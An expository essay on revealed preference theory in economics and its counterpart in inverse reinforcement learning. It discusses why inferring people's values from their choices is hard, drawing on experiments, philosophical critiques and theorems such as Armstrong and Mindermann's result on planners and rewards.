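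Samuelson was trying to rebuild the theory of demand, which predicts how much people will buy at different prices and incomes. He began with a restriction on choices that anyone could check. Suppose a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another. She has then revealed a preference for the first basket over the second. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, she never also reveals a preference for the second over the first. In symbols, if she buys x at prices p and a different basket y at prices q, then

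if p·y ≤ p·x, then q·x > q·y

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. So if she could have afforded y when she bought x, then x must have been too expensive when she bought y. (This assumes that she spends her whole budget.)

Here is a shopper who violates the axiom. On Monday a roll costs 1 and an egg costs 2, and on Tuesday a roll costs 2 and an egg costs 1.

| Day | Cost of 4 rolls and 3 eggs | Cost of 6 rolls and 1 egg | What she buys |
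|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 + 6 = 10 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 4 rolls and 3 eggs |
| Tuesday | 8 + 3 = 11 | 12 + 1 = 13 | 6 rolls and 1 egg |

On Monday a shopper bought basket A for 10 when she could have bought basket B for 8. On Tuesday she bought B for 13 when she could have bought A for 11. If she had a fixed ranking of baskets, without ties, and always bought the highest one she could afford, she couldn't have made both choices.

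The weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time, so it misses some inconsistencies. Suppose a man has 2 coins a day to spend on a drink.

| Day | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Price of cocoa | What he buys | What else he could afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Tea | Coffee |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Coffee | Cocoa |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Cocoa | Tea |

No two of these choices conflict, but he has revealed a preference for tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea, so we can't rank the three drinks. The strong axiom rules out circles like this of any length. The encyclopedia article *Revealed Preference* credits Hendrik Houthakker with proving that a person's demand could come from an ordering if and only if it satisfies the strong axiom.

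Houthakker published his proof in 1950. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases (Beck, 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). A utility function gives each basket a number, with higher numbers for baskets higher in the ordering. Economists now use such functions to predict people's choices in situations nobody has observed yet.

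### An ordering of what?

The theorems let an economist represent consistent choices by an ordering, but they don't show that the ordering reflects what the person cares about. Suppose a student does the weekly shopping for an elderly neighbour, who has told him exactly what she likes. His purchases satisfy the strong axiom, so an economist can construct a utility function from them. That function describes the neighbour's preferences, which may differ from the student's own. A man who always bought the heaviest basket he could afford would also choose consistently, even if he didn't care about weight.

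A utility function may also fail to show how strong a person's preferences are. If a patient prefers strong painkillers to weak ones and weak ones to none, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ordering, and so do 100, 2 and 1, so neither set measures how badly she wants relief. Her willingness to pay is an unreliable measure, because a poor patient in agony may offer less than a rich one with a mild headache.

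Even a violation of the axioms is hard to interpret. The shopper with the rolls and eggs may have stopped liking eggs overnight, or she may have had guests on Tuesday. An economist who concludes that she has no consistent ordering has to assume that her tastes and circumstances stayed the same, which he can't learn from the two receipts.

Timur Kuran, in *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), separates two meanings of the claim that actions reveal preferences. A man who joins a riot against the government reveals that he would rather riot than not, which is a truism. It doesn't follow that he wants a new government, since he may think it is dangerous not to join.

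### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we can't even tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do. In his example, a guest would like an apple but takes nothing out of politeness, because only one is left in the bowl. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one.

A guest may want an apple but also want to leave one for somebody else. If he can have an apple or nothing, he chooses nothing. If he can have that apple, another apple or nothing, he chooses an apple. His reasoning is sound, but an observer who knows only the options will be puzzled, because the guest seems to prefer nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second.

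The usual reply is to describe the guest's options more finely. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, so he never reversed his preference. That is surely right about the guest, but the same reply could explain away any inconsistency. We could say that six rolls on Tuesday are different from six rolls on Monday, and then the shopper never violated the axiom either. If we can redescribe the options whenever we like, no choices will count as inconsistent and we will learn nothing from the axioms. To decide which differences matter, it helps to know that the guest cares about manners and that the shopper doesn't care what day it is.

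### Romeo's mistake

Romeo finds Juliet lying in a tomb and drinks poison. He would much rather have lived with her, and he could have if he had waited for her to wake. He chose death because he believed she was already dead. An observer who knew Juliet was only drugged, and who looked only at what Romeo did, would conclude that he preferred death to life with her. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues from such cases that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference.

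Beck discusses a less tragic case, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that she likes wasabi by the spoonful will probably be wrong about what she does next.

Knowing what people believe would help, but we can infer their beliefs from their choices only if we already know what they want. For example, if we assume that someone wants to stay dry, her taking an umbrella is evidence that she expects rain. We could ask people what they believe instead, but that would give up Samuelson's plan of relying on choices alone.

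Game theory, which studies decisions whose outcome depends on what other people do, raises a further problem. Suppose Ann is deciding whether to ask Bill for a loan. Her decision depends partly on how much worse it would be for her to be refused than not to ask. But only Bill can choose between lending and refusing. If Ann's preferences were just her choices, she would have no preference between those two outcomes, and we couldn't explain why she hesitates. A defender of this view could appeal to what she *would* choose if the decision were hers, but nobody has observed that choice.

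Hausman (2011) argues in *Revealed-Preference Theory* that economists in practice treat preferences as states of mind that determine choices only together with beliefs, even though some economists claim to define preferences by choices.

### Acting on principle

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If knowing that people are being tortured makes you ill, he calls this sympathy, and helping them is partly a way to make yourself feel better. If the knowledge doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, he calls this commitment. A person acting from commitment may choose an option she believes is worse for her than another available one.

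Suppose a woman spends her only free fortnight campaigning against torture, knowing that she would be happier on a beach. Her choice is good evidence that she values ending torture, but it isn't evidence that campaigning is good for her. An economist who measured her welfare by her choices would misjudge it.

Some philosophers would say that she prefers to campaign. On Hausman's view, as Beck describes it, a person's preferences reflect everything she considers relevant, so nobody acts against their own preferences. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it doesn't help economists measure welfare, because satisfying her preferences may not make her better off if they include her principles.

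### Keyboards and unpleasant noises

The guest, Romeo and the campaigner each value something definite, though observers could misidentify it. Some experiments suggest that people often have no definite value in mind until someone asks them to choose.

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported several such experiments in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). In one, they showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average price of about 70 dollars. Each student first treated the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then the students stated the most they would pay for each. They had a reason to answer honestly, because they might really have to buy something.

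Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered 56 dollars on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with 16 dollars for those in the bottom fifth, although the digits should have made no difference. More than 95 per cent of the students still valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines more than the ordinary one. An economist could therefore find sensible demand in each student's answers without noticing that the general level of the prices depended on arbitrary digits.

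In another experiment, students listened to an unpleasant noise through headphones. The researchers asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and another group whether they would for 50 cents. The students then said how much the researchers would have to pay them to listen for various lengths of time. The 50-cent group demanded about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group about 40. Students in both groups wanted more money for longer noises.

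Psychologists call this influence of an irrelevant number anchoring, and other researchers have had less success producing it. In 2014 Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Even the original results give more reason to distrust the amounts people named than their rankings. A hospital could still learn from patients' rankings that they want strong painkillers more than weak ones, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on a survey of how many dollars relief is worth to them.

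### More pain, better remembered

Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and two colleagues found a choice that looks mistaken even as a ranking of the options. Their paper, *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), describes an experiment in which 32 men each went through two trials, one with each hand. In the short trial, the man kept his hand for 60 seconds in water at 14 degrees Celsius, which is painfully cold. In the long trial, he did the same and then kept his hand in the water for 30 more seconds while the water warmed gradually to 15 degrees, which is still unpleasant. Half the men had the short trial first.

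The researchers then told the men that there would be a third trial and asked which of the first two they wanted to repeat. Twenty-two of them, or 69 per cent, chose the long one, which contained all the pain of the short trial and some more.

The men's memories seem to explain this. On the whole, they remembered the long trial as less unpleasant, probably because it ended better and they took little notice of how long it lasted. So their choices showed which trial they remembered as less unpleasant. But an observer who wanted to know which trial had hurt less would have done better to ask the men about their pain while their hands were still in the water.

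### What Twitter's users wanted

Companies also infer preferences from behaviour. In 2023 Twitter (now X) chose which tweets to show people by predicting whether they would, for example, reply to a tweet, retweet it or spend at least two minutes on it. Such an algorithm in effect treats engagement as a sign that people want to see a tweet. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether users wanted to see the tweets the algorithm chose.

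In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected two sets of tweets for each user. One set had the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the other had the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated each tweet, in random order and without knowing which set it came from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

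Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations, on which 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. These are some of the results for the algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
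| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets. Yet users said that they wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the most recent ones, and its political tweets less. Anger could explain this if it often leads people to reply. A user who replies to a tweet already in front of her hasn't chosen to see it instead of another.

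The researchers also worked out what would happen if each user saw the ten tweets they had rated highest. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets by the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

There were only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a real platform might do better. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. And the study compared tweets at a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether people would still want the same tweets after a year of seeing them.

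### Economics without minds

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended relying on choices in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They thought that economists should explain and predict choices, and that evidence about brains or feelings can't refute a theory that is only about choices. In a sentence Hausman quotes, they say that in the standard approach "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous".

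On this view, the cold-water experiment doesn't threaten economics, because an economist can record that most of the men preferred the long trial and needn't care that it hurt more. Gul and Pesendorfer added that economists don't try to improve people's goals, and that standard economics can't distinguish choices made for happiness from those made out of duty or on impulse.

This position is consistent, but anyone who adopts it gives up the claim that choosing something shows that a person values it in any sense beyond choosing it. If "she prefers it" means only "she chooses it", then we can't cite her preference as evidence that it matters to her. Nor can we say that she chose it *because* she preferred it, since that would only mean that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that a theory can explain without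 giving causes, by bringing many separate facts under a single pattern. That may be enough for an economist studying a thousand purchases, but it won't help a friend understand why Ann hesitated to ask for the loan.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) offers a more moderate defence. Thoma accepts that economists need to know something about people's minds, but only to describe the options. She says economists should describe options in a way that fits the person's beliefs, and should mention any feature the person perceives if its presence or absence would change the person's choice. On this view, preferences are patterns in choices among options described this way, and economists needn't say what in the mind produces the patterns.

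These rules deal with the earlier cases. Romeo chose between dying and living without Juliet, because those were the options as he saw them. The guest refused the *last* apple, and the number of apples belongs in the description because it changes his choice.

Beck objects that a feature changes someone's choice because the person cares about it. If so, Thoma's rule still requires the information about motives that she hoped to avoid. Thoma could answer that we can find out which features matter, without asking why, by varying them and watching what people choose. For example, we could put a second apple in the bowl. This seems a good answer if we only want to predict what the guest will do. But he may leave the last apple out of consideration, fear of his host or superstition, and these motives reflect quite different values.

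Observers can also miss a feature because it never varies while they are watching. In another of Thoma's examples, which Beck discusses, a woman usually drinks coffee because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to keep calm. Someone who sees her only on days without important meetings will conclude that she simply prefers coffee. That conclusion fits everything they have seen, but it will lead them to predict wrongly that she will drink coffee before an important meeting.

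The philosopher Francesco Guala thinks preferences are dispositions that depend on belief, and he rejects the choice between treating them as patterns of behaviour and treating them as mental states. A sugar lump is soluble even if it never gets wet. Similarly, Romeo was disposed to choose life with Juliet if he believed he could have it, even though he never got the chance. Different mechanisms can produce the same disposition in different agents, which would explain why economists are reluctant to say what preferences consist of. On this account, choices are evidence of preferences, as dissolving is evidence of solubility, but the evidence can mislead.

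### Choices to set aside

If some choices mislead, we might hope to identify those and rely on the rest. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed this idea in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They start by counting all of a person's choices, and judge one thing better for her than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available.

Suppose a student would pay up to 16 dollars for a keyboard after thinking about a low number, and up to 56 after thinking about a high one. She will always choose the keyboard over 10 dollars and 70 dollars over the keyboard, so the keyboard is better for her than 10 dollars and worse than 70. Her choice between the keyboard and 30 dollars depends on which number she thought about, so Bernheim and Rangel make no judgement there. This is an honest way to treat conflicting evidence, but the more people contradict themselves, the less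 we can learn from it about what is good for them.

Bernheim and Rangel let economists reach more conclusions by setting aside choices made by people who misunderstood their options. In one of their examples, an American visitor to London looks left, sees nothing and steps in front of a car coming from the right. His choice doesn't show that he wanted to be hit, because he thought the road was clear.

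We know he made a mistake partly from observable facts about his attention. He looked the wrong way, and he would have waited if he had seen the car. We also assume that he wanted to reach the other side alive. This is one of the best-founded judgements we can make about what someone values, since he has carefully crossed thousands of other roads.

It is harder to say whether the men with their hands in cold water made a mistake. If someone had explained that the long trial was the same as the short one plus half a minute of milder pain, most would presumably have chosen the short one. That suggests they chose the long trial because they misremembered it, much as Romeo chose the poison because he was misinformed. But one of them might say that the pain is soon over while the memory lasts for years, and that he would accept another half-minute of discomfort for a better memory. In that case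 his choice was not a mistake, and an economist who set it aside would be deciding for him that pain matters more than the memory of it.

The same problem arises with Twitter's users. The company could say that people's behaviour shows what they really want, while surveys show only what they would like to want. The users could reply that they engage on impulse and answer surveys after some thought. Many of us will at first trust the users' considered answers over their impulses. Those answers also favoured tweets from their own political side, and anyone who began to doubt reflection for that reason would be using "suspect" to mean "choices I don't approve of".

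Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin show in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* that what we can infer about people's preferences from their choices depends on our theory of their mistakes. In one example, a coin lands heads six times in a row, and a man then arranges to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails in a row, he does the opposite. If he has the gambler's fallacy, and believes that a run of heads makes tails more likely, we can infer that he likes blueberries more. If he just enjoys betting on a change, we can't infer which berries he prefers.

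He could also believe the reverse, that runs tend to continue. After six heads, he would expect another head, and his choice would get him huckleberries if he was right. So a man who prefers huckleberries could make the same choices. This is non-identifiability again, and more tosses of the same kind would not show which he prefers. Offering him a bowl of each could, as long as we assume that he wants to eat the one he picks. Computer scientists face a general form of this problem when they try to infer what people want from behaviour that may be irrational.

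All these methods also assume that removing the mistakes from people's choices will leave a consistent set of preferences. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reject this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They think economists who correct people's choices picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each of us, whose preferences we would follow if our psychology didn't interfere. They find this model problematic as both psychology and philosophy.

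Suppose a customer in a cafeteria takes whichever is at the front of the counter, the cake or the fruit. She knows what each will do to her health, has plenty of self-control, and isn't confused. When the cake is in front of her, she feels like cake. There may be no further fact about which she really prefers. If there isn't, the manager can't use her preference to decide what to put at the front. If he puts the fruit there because it is healthier, he is relying on his own view that her health matters more than the pleasure of the cake.

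## Can an algorithm infer values from observed behaviour?

The cafeteria manager sees each customer make a single choice. Computer scientists try to infer what people want from long sequences of actions, such as a drive across town, in which each action affects what the person can do next. They have to write down exactly what they assume about how people choose, which makes it easier to see how much of a conclusion comes from the behaviour and how much from the assumptions.

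### From actions to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a computer a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The computer then looks for a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that earns as much reward as possible over time. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They started with a policy and looked for a reward function under which it would earn the most reward. They thought this could help machines learn skills from demonstrations and help scientists identify what a natural system maximises.

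To say when a policy fits a reward function, we need the value of an action, which includes what the action makes possible later:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in situation s. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and the sum is over every situation it could lead to. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if it always picks an action with the highest value.

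Suppose a woman leaving her office can reach a café in one step or a park in two, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the rewards for arriving are c at the café and p at the park, then the café is worth c to her when she sets out and the park is worth 0.9p. She goes to the park, which is optimal if 0.9p is at least as large as c. Rewards of 2 for the park and 1 for the café would explain her choice, but so would 2 and −50, or 0 for both, since every policy is optimal for someone who gets no reward from anything.

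Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward function that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the simplest version of this rule gives the park 1 and the café −1. Those values imply that the woman detests the café, although we know only that she went somewhere else.

An algorithm that learns a skill by observing an expert may not need to identify the expert's values. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Similarly, a machine that goes wherever a woman goes will get roughly the same rewards she does. But a city council that wants to know whether she would welcome another café needs to know what she values.

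### Better actions are exponentially more likely

Real people slip up. If an algorithm assumes that they never do, a single careless turn can leave it with no sensible reward function that fits. Many researchers therefore assume that people choose better actions more often, according to this formula:

P(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, b))

where the sum covers every available action b. Researchers call such a person Boltzmann rational, or noisily rational. The number β measures how reliably she chooses. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. For example, if tea is worth 1 more than coffee to a man, he takes tea 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when β is 3. Expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which seems realistic.

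Chatbot developers often ask people which of two answers is better. They then fit a reward function on the similar assumption that people choose the better answer with a probability given by this formula.

The formula treats mistakes as random, but many of them are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She misses it because she underestimated the work, as people usually do, not because she wanted to. An algorithm that models her mistakes wrongly might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

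### What more data can settle

Ng and Russell's degeneracy is a case of non-identifiability, in which different hypotheses fit all the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) distinguish three sources of non-identifiability in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

One source is rescaling. If we double all of the woman's rewards, or add 5 to each of them in a task of fixed length, the same policies remain best. These changes are harmless, just as a thermometer is equally accurate in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

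Another source of ambiguity is that we have seen too few environments. We know only what the woman does when the café is one step away and the park is two. If we could move them around, close one of them or put a cinema in between, her choices would narrow down the possible rewards. With enough variety we could work out the rewards completely, apart from rescaling, provided we knew that she chose optimally.

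Armstrong and Mindermann consider the case where we also don't know how rational she is. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including her biases and mistakes. If we don't know her planner, we may be unable to work out her rewards even after watching her in every possible environment.

### The man who always takes tea

To prove this, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), in which p is a planner and R is a reward function. The pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π, which means that a person with this planner and these wants would behave in exactly this way. Their theorem is:

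*For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.*

The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

Suppose a man finds tea and coffee in the office kitchen every morning and always takes tea. At least three pairs fit his behaviour:

| How he chooses | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| He takes the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
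| He takes tea by reflex, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |
| He takes the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |

So he may like tea and choose well, he may want nothing, or he may dislike tea and always choose the worst option. Most of us will find only the explanation in the top row believable, but his behaviour doesn't rule out the others.

Asking him what he values wouldn't settle the question. A policy covers everything a person does, including what he says, so the theorem applies to his answer too. For example, a man who always acts against his own wishes might say he loves tea because he doesn't want us to believe that he does.

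Using probabilities doesn't avoid the problem either, because the probability of a policy given a reward function depends on how likely we take each planner to be. Suppose we first think the man is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. We also think there is a 90 per cent chance that he takes the drink he prefers, a 5 per cent chance that he takes the other one, and a 5 per cent chance that he has a fixed habit, which is as likely to be for tea as for coffee. When we see him take tea, the probability that he prefers it rises to 92.5 per cent. If we had instead given 90 per cent to his taking the drink he likes less and 5 per cent to his taking the one he prefers, it would fall to 7.5 per cent. Seeing him take tea on a thousand more mornings would change neither figure, because every explanation that fits the first morning also predicts the rest.

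The theorem supports something close to the last step of the longer argument, that we can't learn values by observing behaviour, but it doesn't depend on the gap between models and reality. The observer in the theorem has a model that perfectly predicts the man's behaviour, but still can't tell how much of that behaviour to attribute to what the man wants and how much to how he chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's law. The comparison is a little loose, because what a man wants is itself a fact about him, and his wanting something doesn't mean he ought to have it.

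Looking inside people's heads might help. In another of their examples, a poker player with a very strong hand must call or fold. Her opponent can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites here. If we could see that she was thinking about the cards and ignoring his manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first need to know which events in her brain represent the cards and which represent his manner.

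### Half of the worst

Suppose a robot has to serve the man a drink and knows nothing except that he has always taken tea. We can measure how badly it does by its regret, which is the difference between the reward it could have obtained for him and the reward it did obtain:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Here π is the robot's policy, V(π, R) is the reward the robot can expect from it if the man's reward function is R, and V*(R) is the reward from the best policy for R. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2017. For every policy π,

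max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

The maximum on the left is over all reward functions R, while the maximum on the right is over all reward functions and all policies π′. So whatever the robot does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the greatest possible regret.

Let the rewards for tea and coffee lie between −1 and 1. The greatest possible regret is 2, when the robot serves a drink worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If the robot always serves tea, its regret may be 2, because the man may hate tea and love coffee. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is at most 1, half the maximum, and no policy can guarantee a lower average.

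The bound is about the worst case, so a robot that thinks the man probably likes tea can reasonably serve it instead of tossing a coin. But the robot needs some assumption about his planner to conclude that he probably likes tea.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often face rival hypotheses that fit all the data. For example, no observation can rule out the hypothesis that Mars vanishes when nobody is observing it, but people commonly reject it because they prefer simple explanations. We might hope to reject the idea that the man hates tea in the same way.

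Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They prove two results, assuming the programming language is reasonable.

They prove that some absurd pairs of planner and reward function are nearly as simple as any fitting pair could be. Suppose the shortest program for a woman's policy, which covers everything she would do in any situation, is a million characters long. We can turn any planner and reward function that fit her into a program for her policy by adding an instruction, say 20 characters long, to run one on the other. So no fitting pair can be shorter than 999,980 characters, or the policy would have a shorter program. But we can also turn the policy into a pair by adding, say, 30 characters that mean "do this whatever the rewards are, and let all the rewards be zero". This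 pair describes her as acting purely on reflex and wanting nothing, and it is at most 50 characters longer than the shortest possible pair.

The same method can model the woman as someone who never makes a mistake. We give a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. This was the sensible explanation in the office kitchen, but applied to a whole life, it means that the student wanted to miss her deadline and the American in London wanted to step in front of the car.

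They also prove that reversing a pair of planner and reward adds almost no complexity. If we change the sign of every reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of what it pursued before, the two changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same, while the program needs little more than two minus signs. So we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from the exact opposite.

It is only a conjecture that the *right* pair, or any pair we would find reasonable, is more complex than these, but Armstrong and Mindermann give several arguments for it. A reasonable pair has to specify exactly how strong each bias is. In the experiment with social security numbers, for instance, it would have to account for why the digits affected the prices people offered for some goods more than for others. Which pairs are reasonable also depends on judgements about what is rational, and people differ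 in those judgements. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have also long searched, without success, for a simple way to get from behaviour to values.

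These arguments are plausible, but much of the case does not depend on them. Even if the right pair were as simple as the absurd ones, simplicity would give us no reason to choose it over them. If the conjecture is true, simplicity favours the wrong answer.

The dependence on programming language is a more serious limitation. We could design a language in which the right pair has the one-character name "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters, but we would already have to know which pair was right. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but the kinds of operation the proofs need, such as adding a minus sign or finding the largest number in a list, are short in all the usual languages.

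Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. They sketch a proof that the problem remains when the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. That requirement excludes the reflex pair, but an explanation that combines one absurd account for half of all situations with another for the rest can still meet it.

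Simplicity may still help us predict what people will do in new situations. The difficulty is in then working out which parts of the predicted behaviour reflect what people want and which are mistakes.

### Putting the biases in by hand

One response is to study how people go wrong and include those errors in the algorithm's model of people. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for temptation. Its model of temptation divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures the person's impatience. If k is 1 and we measure delay in days, 100 dollars now is worth 100, and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55. But 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 3.23, and 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 3.44. So the person plans to wait for the 110 dollars, but takes the 100 dollars when day 30 comes.

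In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. An algorithm that assumed perfect rationality couldn't explain her route, because there was another doughnut shop closer to where she started. Evans and colleagues can explain it by saying that she preferred the café but didn't foresee the temptation. Beth, who has similar tastes, foresees it and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop.

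The researchers then gave their model three episodes in which the same person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café. A version that left out temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as random noise. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly divided. In another experiment, 120 people saw earlier trips to the café and then rated explanations for walks like Alice's and Beth's. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

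These experiments tested whether the model's inferences about what Alice wanted matched people's, not whether either were correct. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard should be a priority. The model also defines her preference as what she would choose if delay didn't matter. Alice might accept that description, or she might say that she likes doughnuts and only thinks she ought to like salad, and her route would be the same either way.

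False beliefs add further explanations. If a noodle shop near the café has closed, Beth could also have taken the long route because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop had closed. The model assigns a probability to each explanation instead of choosing one. People who wrote their own explanations came up with much the same list.

### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn both how someone plans and what they want. They used simulated people because they couldn't have checked the answers with real ones.

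The simulated people walked around random maps of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some always planned perfectly. Others gave in to temptation, took a longer route to avoid it, looked only a few steps ahead, or were too confident or too cautious about slipping. There was also a noisy version of each, which made twelve kinds in all. The researchers inferred rewards from the behaviour, worked out the best policy for the inferred rewards, and measured how much of the greatest possible true reward it earned. These are the averages over the twelve kinds:

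| What the algorithm assumed or learned | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people choose perfectly | 67% |
| Assumed that people are noisily rational | 80% |
| Learned how people plan from 7,000 tasks whose rewards it knew | 90% |
| Started from perfect planning, then learned planning and rewards together | 86% |
| Learned planning and rewards together from nothing | 3% |

The bottom row is close to what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The version in that row inferred almost nothing about what people wanted, but it was the best at predicting what they would do. On new maps it correctly predicted 72 per cent of a perfect planner's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from perfect planning.

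Both successful versions relied on something beyond the observed behaviour. One started from the assumption that people are roughly rational. The other was given in advance what people wanted in 7,000 tasks. With real people, somebody would have to decide what they wanted.

Even in these versions, the neural network planned only approximately, and the harm from this outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. When the simulated person planned perfectly and the researchers replaced the network with an almost exact model of perfect planning, the share rose from about 87 per cent to 98 per cent. The researchers also assumed that a person has the same biases in every task, though someone who is reckless on a motorbike may be timid with money. They admit that this is a strong assumption.

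Biases can also make wants easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but we can infer her preference from this only if we know she is an optimist.

### Which wrong models still work

No one will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model still let an algorithm with unlimited data infer a usable reward function.

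Even if the algorithm wrongly assumes that people are Boltzmann rational, it will still find a reward function with the right optimal policies as long as, in every situation, people take the best actions more often than any others and sometimes take each of the others. The exact frequencies don't matter, so this result covers many kinds of carelessness. It doesn't cover Alice if she prefers the café but usually gives in when she is next to the doughnut shop.

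Sometimes we also need to know which of two imperfect policies is better, for example because the best one is too expensive. The formula guarantees a correct ranking of all policies only if it describes people correctly in every respect, except that its value of β may be wrong. If an algorithm instead assumes that people choose perfectly, any error in how it describes them can make its ranking wrong.

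Errors about the discount factor are more troublesome. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, however small the error, some people's behaviour will lead the algorithm to a very wrong reward function. The same is true of small errors about what actions lead to. In 2022 Skalse and Abate had presumed that a small error about the discount factor would do only a little harm.

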